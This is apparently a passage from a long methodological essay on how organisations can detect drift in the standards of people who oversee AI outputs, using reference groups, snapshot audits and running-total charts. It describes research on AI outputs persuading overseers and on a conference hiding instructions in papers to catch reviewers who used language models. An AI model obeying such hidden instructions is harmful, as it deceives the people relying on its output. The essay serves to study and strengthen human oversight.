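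*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separates the effect of the ads people currently see from the effect of what they learned earlier. For several months, one group of users sees the changed ads and another sees the usual ones. Then both groups see the same ads, so any difference between them in this "post-period" must come from what people learned earlier. Google also compares the groups in a similar period before the experiment to check that they behaved alike to begin with.

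The post-period measures learning only at the end of an experiment. To follow the learning as it happens, Google draws a fresh comparison group every day from users who normally see the usual ads, and shows it the changed ads for that day. This group sees the same ads as the long-term group but has almost no history with them, so the difference between the two groups measures the learning so far. In a plot of ten such changes, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The strong long-term effects Google found with this method led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

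This kind of learned change is not necessarily a mistake. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the 2015 research paper behind the method, found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen. People who ignore ads after seeing many bad ones have learned something true, but the experiment would register their change in the same way as one caused by manipulation.

An audit can reproduce the post-period by testing overseers and the reference group without AI help. If the overseers still approve more answers, the change has outlasted the help. The daily comparison is harder to copy. An organisation could ask a few members of the reference group to spend a day reviewing with AI, then compare them with long-serving overseers who see the same outputs and get the same help. Those members could no longer count as unexposed, since Vicente and Matute's participants adopted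 the AI's error in one session. Google has many users to draw on, but a small reference group would shrink with each comparison.

Staggered starting dates are more practical. *Novelty and Primacy*, a Microsoft paper by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), describes a design with three randomly assigned groups. One never gets a new feature, one gets it at the start and one gets it halfway through. In the second half, the early and late groups use the same product, so any difference between them comes from the early group's longer experience. An organisation that hires overseers in batches could draw lots for who starts in January and who in July. Until July, the late starters are an unexposed reference group. After that, comparing the two groups shows how much of the early starters' judgment comes from six months of exposure and how much from the first few days.

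Sadeghi and colleagues mostly recommend a method that needs only the first two groups. It compares the gap between them early and late in the experiment, and treats any change as learning. That works if the feature's immediate effect stays constant. In AI oversight it often won't, because developers keep replacing the models. If a more persuasive version arrives in May, the gap will widen even if exposure has had no cumulative effect on the overseers. This matters less with staggered starts, because both batches are working with the new version when the organisation compares them. Hohnhold and colleagues had a similar problem at Google and found it practically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

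### Reference groups for people who judge AI outputs

No AI company or safety institute appears to have published a comparison of its own overseers with a group kept away from AI, though one may have such a group and not have written about it. The closest published experiments each include part of this design.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to three weeks of conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. However, the participants were seeking personal advice, and the questions were mostly about their relationships. The main findings also compare one chatbot with another. For example, people rated their satisfaction with their social life 5.51 out of 7 after talking to the flattering chatbot and 5.70 after talking to the neutral one.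 This comparison isolates the effect of flattery but can't show effects common to all chatbots. The month-long experiment with OpenAI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI, so comparing those groups has the same limitation.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later experiment with the tissue samples, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about AI errors gave them some protection against picking up the AI's bias. They also had 78 people do the task without AI, who made fewer errors than those with AI help, so the warning had removed only part of the influence. Without this comparison group, the warning might have looked like a solution.

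Some studies subtract the change in the same people's judgments of other cases, instead of the change in other people's judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change their minds about some of the acts, while a second chatbot discussed the others without mentioning morality. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 two weeks later. The paper concludes that the influence lasted and even strengthened. But ratings of the other acts also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Subtracting the change in those ratings leaves a fall of 0.47 points on both occasions, so the influence lasted but there is little sign that it grew.

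Using cases as the reference requires fewer people, but an influence that spreads to all of a person's judgments will also shift their ratings of the reference cases, and subtracting that shift will remove the influence from the result. The two sets of cases also have to be similar. Here the chatbot argued for leniency about acts that people had rated severely, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle even without persuasion. The researchers report further checks that rule out this tendency as the explanation.

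Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, applied the same subtraction to experts' ratings of AI outputs. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper on a scale from 0 to 10. The team then tuned its system to choose ideas the researchers would like better, and typically about three weeks later the researchers rated a new selection together with the same published idea. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than before, but the unchanged published idea rose by 0.44, so the subtraction left no improvement.

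The evidence for that conclusion is weak because each person rated only one repeated idea. The corrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, so the system may have improved. The rise in the unchanged idea's score could also be chance. If the researchers' standards did shift, the study can't establish whether AI contributed, because all of them had been reading AI-generated ideas. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a second group of researchers who rated only ideas written by people.

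## Keeping a reference group unexposed and competent

A reference group that starts out unexposed and well matched to the overseers can be of little use a year later. Its members can be exposed to AI through colleagues, the news and chatbots at home. The people who most want to use AI may refuse the job or leave it, and those who stay may no longer be able to follow the outputs they are supposed to judge.

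### Contamination

Contamination is exposure that reaches the reference group in spite of the separation. If a share *c* of AI's effect on the overseers leaks across, the audit measures only the rest:

measured gap = true effect × (1 − *c*)

With a leak of 30%, a measured gap of 5 points implies a true effect of 5 / 0.7, or about 7.1 points (invented figures). The correction depends heavily on the estimated leak, since a leak of 10% would imply a true effect of 5.6 points and one of 50% would imply 10. Dividing by 0.7 also increases the margin of error, from 3 points to 4.3.

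Contamination also increases the number of people an audit needs. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, calculated that a medical trial needing 116 participants would need 236 if 30% of the control group were contaminated. The number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*)², where *c* is the contaminated share of the control group, so 30% contamination roughly doubles it. In the earlier example, detecting a five-point shift would then take about 127 people in each group instead of 62. The larger audit would still measure the shift as only 3.5 points.

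An organisation can reduce the leak by assigning whole teams by lot, so that people who work together are in the same group. But teammates tend to change together, so the audit again needs the correction for clustering. With teams of 20 and an invented correlation of 0.1 between teammates' changes, the sample has to be 2.9 times as large. The leak alone would require a sample that large only if it exceeded about 41%.

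Torgerson therefore advised researchers to assign individuals in most cases and recruit more of them. That advice came from medical trials, where patients might pass on tips about diet or smoking, but anyone can use AI directly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. They class the spread of AI between groups as a familiar problem for which the standard remedies are no longer adequate. Assigning teams may be worth the extra cost when an organisation needs to know how large the drift is, not just whether it exists.

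Members of a reference group are most directly exposed to AI when they use it themselves. This happened at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where some reviewers had agreed to judge papers without AI. None of them had strongly preferred the alternative policy of allowing some AI use. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They caught 506 reviewers who had broken the agreement, in a total of 795 reviews.

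Those 795 were about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use it must have been higher. The organisers acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless users.

Asking people whether they used AI would probably reveal even less. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones on two websites for paid online work and looked for signs of AI use, such as large blocks of pasted text. They suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific, none of whom admitted it, and by 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the samples were so small that the improvement could be chance. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk,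 at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers.

An earlier study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that AI had written about a third of the summaries it collected on Prolific in July 2023. AI saves a lot of effort in summarising, so the lower figure for the drone survey doesn't show that people have become more honest. Employees with a steady job may also behave better than strangers earning $1.25 for a survey.

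Unexposed people with the right skills are scarce. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of American employees used AI at work daily as of August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. In the technology industry, where an organisation would look for people to review code, 44% used it daily. These figures leave out use at home.

People can also be exposed without using a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that control groups with internet access may encounter AI through search engines and AI-written web pages. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for traces of AI in 737,083 hours of podcasts. In unscripted science and technology episodes, the use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT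 used often, rose to about 44% above its expected level. It later fell below that level, so an estimate of indirect exposure from one year may not hold for the next.

Some of those speakers had presumably used ChatGPT themselves, and borrowing a word is a much smaller change than adopting a standard. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of influence through other people. Participants played a game in which accepting early losses led to much larger rewards. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered this strategy. In 15 other groups, the first generation of players included machines that had found it, and each later generation learned from the one before. In nine of those groups, people used the strategy in every later generation, although only the first learners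 could have copied a machine directly.

The players could see one another's average scores, so they could easily recognise the better strategy. In a simulation where players copied at random, the machines' advantage did not spread in this way. An AI-taught technique that visibly improves reviewing would therefore probably reach a reference group sooner than a subtle, unscored change in what overseers consider acceptable.

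*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking actual exposure with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Dropping people who broke the ban on AI would undo the benefit of drawing lots, because they probably differ from people who kept to it. An auditor does better to compare everyone as originally assigned, then divide the gap by the difference in exposure rates. If all the overseers and 30% of the reference group used AI, a gap of 5 points again becomes 7.1. In simulations reported in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, adjusting for who had complied gave less biased results than dropping people or making no correction. But the simple division assumes that AI affected the rule-breakers as much as the overseers and did not affect anyone else in the reference group. The second assumption fails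 if AI influences people through their colleagues.

### Selection

Strict enforcement reduces contamination but makes the job less attractive, and the people it puts off may be the ones AI influences most. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied how AI affects programming speed. In its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks (plausible range 2 to 39%).

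METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on their own projects and submitted more than 800 tasks. Before each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

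METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Because the experiment lost many of the developers and tasks for which AI made the most difference, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers, but it thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason they declined.

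Other problems arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The quality of the work sometimes differed between the two conditions. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gave weight to the missing developers and tasks and estimated a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high figure and does not offer it as a best guess.

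METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce withholding, but METR expects it to put off more developers and make effects harder to detect. A drift audit with a reference group already uses fixed cases and assigns people rather than tasks, so it avoids the problem of withheld tasks. However, refusals to take part are likely to be a bigger problem than they were for METR.

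METR studied what the developers it lost expected of AI, but not their values. People who accept an AI-free post presumably expect less from AI, trust it less or enjoy working things out for themselves. Assigning posts by lot among people who would take either one keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to people with these traits. AI enthusiasts may adopt more of an AI's judgments, so the audit could understate drift in a workforce full of them. Paying people who turn down the AI-free post to judge the test cases once would at least show whether their standards differ at the start.

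The comparison can be wrong if members leave after the draw. Suppose a reference group has 40 members. Over six months, 30 of them don't change and 10 become 16 points more lenient, so the group's average rises by 4 points. The overseers' average rises by 9, so the induced drift is 5. If the ten lenient members leave before the second test, the reference group's average change falls to zero and the audit measures an induced drift of 9. Paying former members to take the final test, and counting them in their original group, avoids much of this error.

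### The competence gap

A reference group may also disagree with the overseers because it can't follow the work. Suppose overseers reject a long piece of code after an AI points out a security hole, while the reference group approves it because none of its members spotted the hole. The two groups may still have the same standards. In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, people who had never seen the machines' strategy would probably have marked the early losses as mistakes.

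If a group's lack of skill is constant, it does little harm to a before-and-after comparison because it affects both scores. A change in the skill gap between the groups is more of a problem. Overseers may learn from AI to find more faults, or they may lose the ability to find faults without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such skill loss among the harms that researchers should report. Testing both groups without AI treats them equally, but if a case is too hard for anyone to judge unaided, both groups will be guessing and the test may miss even a large change in standards.

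Auditors can separate differences in knowledge from differences in standards by first asking reviewers about the facts, such as whether a program deletes customer records, and then asking whether a program that does so should be approved. In an invented example, the groups disagree on 20 of 100 cases, but on only 6 once both have the correct facts. Most of the original disagreement was then about facts, although some of the drop could be noise. The method works less well when facts and standards are hard to separate, as when reviewers have to decide whether a risk is "serious".

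### Partial remedies

Trials in other fields suggest ways to limit these problems, but nobody appears to have tested them on AI overseers.

The reference group can competently judge short answers, small programs and familiar moral questions without AI help, but overseers depend on AI most in other cases. An overseer might judge a ten-line program as strictly as ever and still have become used to approving 3,000-line programs based on an AI summary.

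**Briefings written by people.** Specialists can investigate a difficult output and write up the facts for both groups. This takes a lot of expert time, and the writer's choice of what to include can decide the verdict. The writer may also have absorbed an AI's priorities or used AI to write the briefing. Two specialists could write separate briefings on some of the cases to show how much the wording matters. The audit would still measure how people judge briefings rather than the outputs themselves.

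Randomly staggering the dates on which staff start using AI helps to separate lasting from momentary influence, and it also makes a reference group easier to keep. People may accept a six-month wait more readily than a permanent ban, so fewer should refuse, and they have less time to fall behind in skill. Phased introduction is also among the solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected. However, the organisation loses any long-term comparison, because no unexposed staff remain once the last batch has started. Each batch may also begin with a different system, because models change quickly. Four new frontier models launched during a single biology trial, according to an account published by METR (2026).

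**Comparison by degree of exposure.** If everyone has been exposed, an auditor can compare light and heavy users. Suppose people who spend 5, 15 and 25 hours a week with AI outputs approve 64%, 67% and 70% of the test cases. The approval rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for each weekly hour. Extending the line back to zero hours gives 62.5%, which suggests that exposure has raised the heaviest users' approval rate by 7.5 points.

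That estimate assumes that the AI's influence grows linearly with exposure. Vicente and Matute's participants adopted an AI's error in a single session, so much of the influence may come early. If all of it came in the first few hours, light and heavy users would approve the same share of cases, and the audit would find no difference between them. The audit can reliably measure only the effect of additional exposure.

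The hours also need to be assigned at random. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. Most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where careless answers were common, so the difference may have had little to do with AI.

### The people held out

Members of a reference group do slower and sometimes duller work, and they get no practice with tools that other employers may expect them to know. Higher pay is fair compensation and should reduce refusals, but it also gives people a reason to take the job and use AI secretly. Monitoring makes secret use harder but reduces privacy. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording only as a last resort.

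An organisation should obtain consent before it randomly assigns people to groups. Torgerson describes a trial of counselling against heart disease in which researchers assigned people to groups first and then let them choose whether to take part. Nearly twice as many people joined the control group, which was more attractive. People in the counselling group were also less likely to smoke, so the groups differed before the counselling began. With AI, more people would probably decline the control group instead.

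Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so consent means more if turning down the post has no effect on their career. They also need to know how long the restriction on AI use lasts, what the employer records and whether the rules cover their own time. An employer can hardly justify or enforce a ban on using AI at home. A rule limited to working hours is easier to accept, but it allows the after-hours use that *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about. The auditor then has to estimate that exposure and accept a less certain result.

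## Checking overseers against records of their earlier judgments

A reference group has to stay away from AI for as long as the audit runs. An audit based on a snapshot of earlier judgments needs unexposed people only at the start, because those records don't change if the people are later exposed to AI.

### Steps of a snapshot audit

1. Choose a fixed set of cases that resembles the overseers' real work and includes hard ones.
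2. Before the overseers start working with AI, ask them to judge every case twice, about a week apart, and to write a short reason for each verdict.
3. Seal part of the set, so that neither the overseers nor the AI's developers can look at it.
4. Months later, mix old cases into the ordinary work without marking them, a few each day.
5. Count the verdicts that have changed since the snapshot, in each direction, for the panel and for each person.
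6. Subtract the changes expected from noise alone, which the two early rounds measure.

The overseers first judged the snapshot cases without AI help, so they have to rejudge them without it. The organisation also has to remove the help from some new cases. Otherwise, the overseers will soon learn that a case with no AI summary is a test.

In an invented example, a panel makes 400 judgments in each of two early rounds, and 64 of them (16%) differ between the rounds, half in each direction. A year later, 88 judgments (22%) differ from the first round, which is six percentage points more than noise explains. Of these, 58 moved towards approval and 30 towards rejection, a net shift of 28 judgments, or seven percentage points, towards approval. The auditor needs both the extra disagreement and the net shift, because a panel that became stricter about medical advice and more lenient about code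 by the same amount would show extra disagreement but no net shift.

The written reasons can show whether people have changed their priorities or only their leniency. When Zhang and colleagues had researchers unknowingly rate the same idea twice, they also collected scores for eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. They found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall rating. One repeated case reveals little about one person, however, because an individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale before the team could confidently call it a real change. Averaging over 40 repeated cases would reduce that threshold to about 0.7 points, if the errors on different cases are independent.

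### Changes of staff and guidelines

The audit measures change in a person only if the same person judges the cases again under the same guidelines. When a new overseer judges the old cases, the result also reflects ordinary differences between people. Suppose members of the original panel approved between 52% and 70% of the set, and a newcomer approves 68%. That is within the original range, so it isn't evidence of drift. If ten newcomers in a row approve about 68%, the organisation's standard has probably shifted, even if no individual's has, perhaps because it now hires or trains people differently.

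New guidelines can change overseers' judgments even when their own views stay the same. For example, if an organisation bans answers that recommend doses of medicine, overseers who follow the ban will reject answers they approved a year earlier. Asking them to apply the old guidelines helps, but people may find it hard to set aside a rule they use every day. When the guidelines change, the panel can also judge the set under both versions in the same week to show how much of the mismatch comes from the new rules.

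### Rater drift in exam scoring

Organisations that run large exams have to keep scoring consistent from year to year, so they check for rater drift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) defines rater drift as changes in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. To detect it, exam organisations use anchor papers, which are old answers with known scores.

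TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, uses the same scoring guide each time it repeats a question. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how current scorers rescore 200 old answers per question as part of their main scoring work. *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) reports that scorers in 2023 gave 88 to 96% of the old answers the same score as scorers in 2019, depending on the subject and grade. Pairs of 2023 scorers agreed with each other on 94 to 97% of answers. The four-year gap therefore seems to have added only a few percentage points of disagreement. The comparison is rough, because the rescoring covered nine or ten questions per grade, while the other figure covers every question that people scored.

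NCES, the government statistics agency responsible for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme, limits how much agreement with an earlier year's scores can differ from the agreement between two scorers in that earlier year. The difference must be within 8 percent for questions worth two or three points and within 10 percent for questions worth four to six. Such a rule can miss drift in one direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that two scorers in the earlier year disagreed on 10% of right-or-wrong answers, each being the more lenient in half of those cases. Later scorers disagree with the old scores on 16%, which is within the margin. If all the extra disagreements are towards leniency, the share of answers marked right has risen by six percentage points.

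*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) used fixed cases to measure drift within a single exam session. Examiners at Keele University's medical school watched 113 students carry out clinical tasks, and some also scored videos of student performances between the live ones. The same video came early in the session for some examiners and late for others. Examiners gave the videos an average score of 19.9 early in the session and 18.6 late in it, on a scale from 6 to 27, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

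The videos were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter towards them. But overall exam scores showed no downward trend. Live students may have improved enough during the session to hide the change, or the examiners may have treated the videos differently because they could tell them from live students. An audit would have the same ambiguity if overseers could recognise the old cases. Auditors also can't assume that drift will be towards strictness. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 8.8% from the first station to the last, and another in which they fell by about 3%.

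Over longer periods, drift in exam scoring has sometimes been small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the scoring company's own staff on three yearly rounds of a test used in several US states. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter, and essay scoring became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The net effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Some of the drifts probably cancelled out. That is fine for a total score but not for oversight, because an overseer who has become stricter about style and more lenient about security holes may approve as many programs as before even though more of them are dangerous.

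Individual raters can also change without moving the average. Myford's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* analysed the scoring of a 2002 English literature exam. Some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring went on, while others began to use the points of the scale differently.

The choice of old cases can make a stable panel appear to drift. In an invented example, overseers would usually approve 900 of 1,000 answers and reject 100, but in each round they depart from their usual verdict on 10% of each group. In the first round they reject 180 answers, half of which they would usually approve. An auditor who wants plenty of rejections to study picks 50 approved and 50 rejected answers. When the overseers judge these again by the same standards, they approve about 70, so their approval rate appears to have risen by 20 points.

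Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found this effect in a large simulation. When they picked equal numbers of answers from each score level, a standard statistical test raised far too many false alarms. Picking answers in proportion to the original scores largely prevented this. They also tested a remedy that works however the auditor picks the answers. It takes the answers that first received a given score and compares their later scores with second scores from the original occasion. In the example above, half of the 50 rejected answers would already have been approved on a second judgment in January, so approving half of them in December is no sign of drift. In simulations without drift, this method gave false alarms only about 2% of the time. It needs second judgments from the start, which is another reason to judge the snapshot cases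 twice.

### Criteria drift among people who grade AI outputs

Exam scorers receive finished guidelines, but people who grade AI outputs often work out what they want as they go. *Who Validates the Validators* (2024) calls the resulting changes criteria drift. In its study, participants wrote criteria for a language model's outputs and then graded the outputs. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. For example, one rule required every item in a response to be a proper noun, and two participants wanted to relax it to most items.

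A snapshot audit would record that change as greater leniency, whether the participants had learned that the original rule was too strict or had lowered their standard to match what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar question about experts who set criteria from their own knowledge and revised them after seeing outputs. The experts may have changed their standards in general or only responded to those particular outputs. Randomly giving experts outputs from different models would help separate the two explanations. If their revisions depend on which model they saw, the outputs are shaping the criteria.

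In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. In the first round they mostly read the answers literally, and sometimes gave good ratings alongside negative comments. In the second they paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging the references' quality. An organisation should therefore let overseers practise on outputs written by people before it takes the snapshot, so that it doesn't mistake their early learning for drift.

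These studies followed people through a few rounds of grading. No published study appears to have tracked graders of AI outputs for months with a large fixed set of cases, so nobody knows how far their criteria would move in long-term work.

### A running total for slow drift

When overseers drift slowly, the change at each audit may be too small to stand out. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are large enough to notice. For each period, the auditor calculates:

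new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation from the snapshot − allowance)

The allowance is the deviation the auditor is willing to ignore. Because the total never goes below zero, a long stretch without drift can't cancel out later drift. The auditor investigates when the total reaches a threshold. The auditor can also keep a separate total for drift in the opposite direction.

In a hypothetical example without noise, a panel's approval rate on the snapshot cases rises by half a percentage point each quarter. The allowance is 1 and the threshold is 5.

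| Quarter | Deviation from snapshot | Deviation minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that required a deviation of five points in a single quarter would trigger an alarm only in the tenth quarter. The running total would also detect a sudden jump of six points immediately. It would not detect a drift that stopped at one point or less. It would also miss a steady drift of half a point per quarter if the auditor compared each quarter only with the one before, because every deviation would then be half a point, below the allowance.

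With real data, the auditor has to balance speed of detection against false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) show this in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, using birth records from a Bristol hospital. They looked for increases in the share of babies with a low Apgar score, a measure of a newborn's condition. The usual rate among first-time mothers was 0.60%. Their CUSUM chart adds about 0.4 for each low score and subtracts about 0.003 for every other birth.

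With a threshold of 1, the chart would take 710 births on average to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score, and would give a false alarm every 1,730 births on average. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would reduce false alarms to one every 4,420 births, but detection would take 1,300 births. Sibanda and Sibanda chose the lower threshold, and the chart gave two alarms in 2005, after the 755th and 1,387th births. The data for that year included 1,966 births to first-time mothers, so they could expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed. The researchers stress that an alarm doesn't necessarily mean worse care, and that any investigation should begin by checking the data.

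In a drift audit, errors in the snapshot need particular care because they affect the total every quarter. Suppose the panel was two points stricter than usual when it made the snapshot. With the allowance and threshold above, its normal judgments would add one point to the total each quarter and set off the alarm in the fifth quarter, even without any drift. Averaging the two early rounds reduces this error, especially if the overseers spread their judgments over several days.

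### Where the comparison with old judgments fails

As in any retest, overseers may remember a case and repeat their old verdict, or familiarity may change how they judge it. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out familiarity as a reason for the higher scores in their second round.

The cases may also leak. Overseers might discuss them, or a developer might train an AI on them, so that overseers later hear the AI's arguments about those cases. Exam designers have a similar problem. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* lists exposure of questions and changes in teaching among the reasons a question's characteristics can change between tests. Sealing some of the cases helps detect leaks, because a leak should affect the open cases more than the sealed ones. A sealed case is no longer fully sealed once overseers have judged it, so a long-running audit needs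 enough sealed cases to use a new batch each time.

Verdicts can also change because the facts have changed. An overseer who approved a summary of a drug's side effects in January should reject it in December if regulators have since found a new danger. The auditor can ask for a verdict based on the facts as they stood in January, or remove the case from every round of the comparison. The reasons overseers wrote down help identify such cases.

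A snapshot contains no verdicts on questions that nobody had asked when the overseers made it. If overseers who used to review short answers now approve an AI agent's purchases, the old cases don't test most of their current work, and the audit could miss a shift in their standards for purchases. Adding new cases every year helps, but by then the overseers have been exposed to AI. For those cases, the only substitute for an earlier verdict would be a computer model's prediction from the old judgments.

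The same problem affects the whole audit if the organisation takes its snapshot too late. Suppose AI moved the panel by five points before the snapshot and by two points afterwards (invented figures). The audit can find only the later two. Vicente and Matute's participants adopted an AI's error in a single session, so even a snapshot from the end of an overseer's first week may be too late.

Even honest overseers can match their old answers while judging new cases differently. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators* gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Training can have the same effect. NAEP uses answers from earlier years both to qualify scorers and to monitor consistency. If an organisation trains overseers on its snapshot cases, good results on those cases may show only that they learned the expected answers. It needs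 separate sets for training and auditing, along with new cases that closely resemble the sealed ones. If approvals rise on the new cases but not on the old ones, the overseers may be recognising the old cases, although the AI's answers may also have improved.

Even a well-run snapshot audit can't show whether AI caused the drift it measures. Exam scorers' judgments drift without any AI, and a snapshot combines this background drift with any drift caused by AI. To separate the two, the organisation needs a reference group that judges the same cases at the start and again at each audit.

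## Slow drift that every point of comparison shares

Comparing overseers with a reference group can't reveal drift that both groups share. Such drift becomes hard to avoid over several years, because the overseers, the reference group, the auditors and the people who write the guidelines all live in the same society.

### Shifting baselines in ecology

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, described this kind of drift in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal. If a stock loses 20% in each generation (an invented figure), no generation sees a loss of more than 20%, but after five generations only about a third of the fish remain.

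Researchers distinguish between generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time, and personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget it. An oversight team could have both. New recruits would take the current outputs as their baseline, while a veteran whose standards had shifted might sincerely believe they had stayed the same.

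Differences between what old and young people remember are not enough to establish either kind of shifting baseline. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth, Rist and colleagues required researchers to show first that the world had changed, and then that the changes people perceived were consistent with the data. Without that evidence, older people who remember more birds may just be nostalgic. An auditor should be equally careful with a veteran who says that reviewers used to be stricter.

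The evidence from nature conservation is thin and mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found signs of the syndrome. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the study found generational amnesia, and personal amnesia in a few participants. Older people were more likely to know that house sparrows and tree pipits had declined, and more likely to support protecting them. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant people thought each species was, or should be. The differences were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample confirmed them.

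### How quickly unusual temperatures become normal

People's sense of what is normal can also shift within a few years, without a change of generation. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for that week in 1981–1990.

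People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold or a hot, humid week was unusually hot, but the effect wore off. After more than five years of the same unusual cold, people no longer found it worth mentioning. The pattern suggests they judged the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

They might have stopped commenting because the cold no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had come to expect these temperatures but were still bothered by them.

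Overseers might get used to a harmful kind of output in the same way. An organisation could check for this by tracking harm separately from the overseers' opinions, for example by counting how often customers later report that approved advice was wrong. If these reports increase while the approval rate stays the same, the overseers may have come to accept something they should reject. The comparison with weather is limited, because mentioning something is different from judging whether it is acceptable. Moore and colleagues also note that people may find it harder to get used to storms or floods than to average temperatures.

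A baseline that follows events at a distance also hides how far a trend has gone. If conditions change by *r* a year and people compare them with what they knew *L* years ago on average, then:

gap people notice = *r* × *L*

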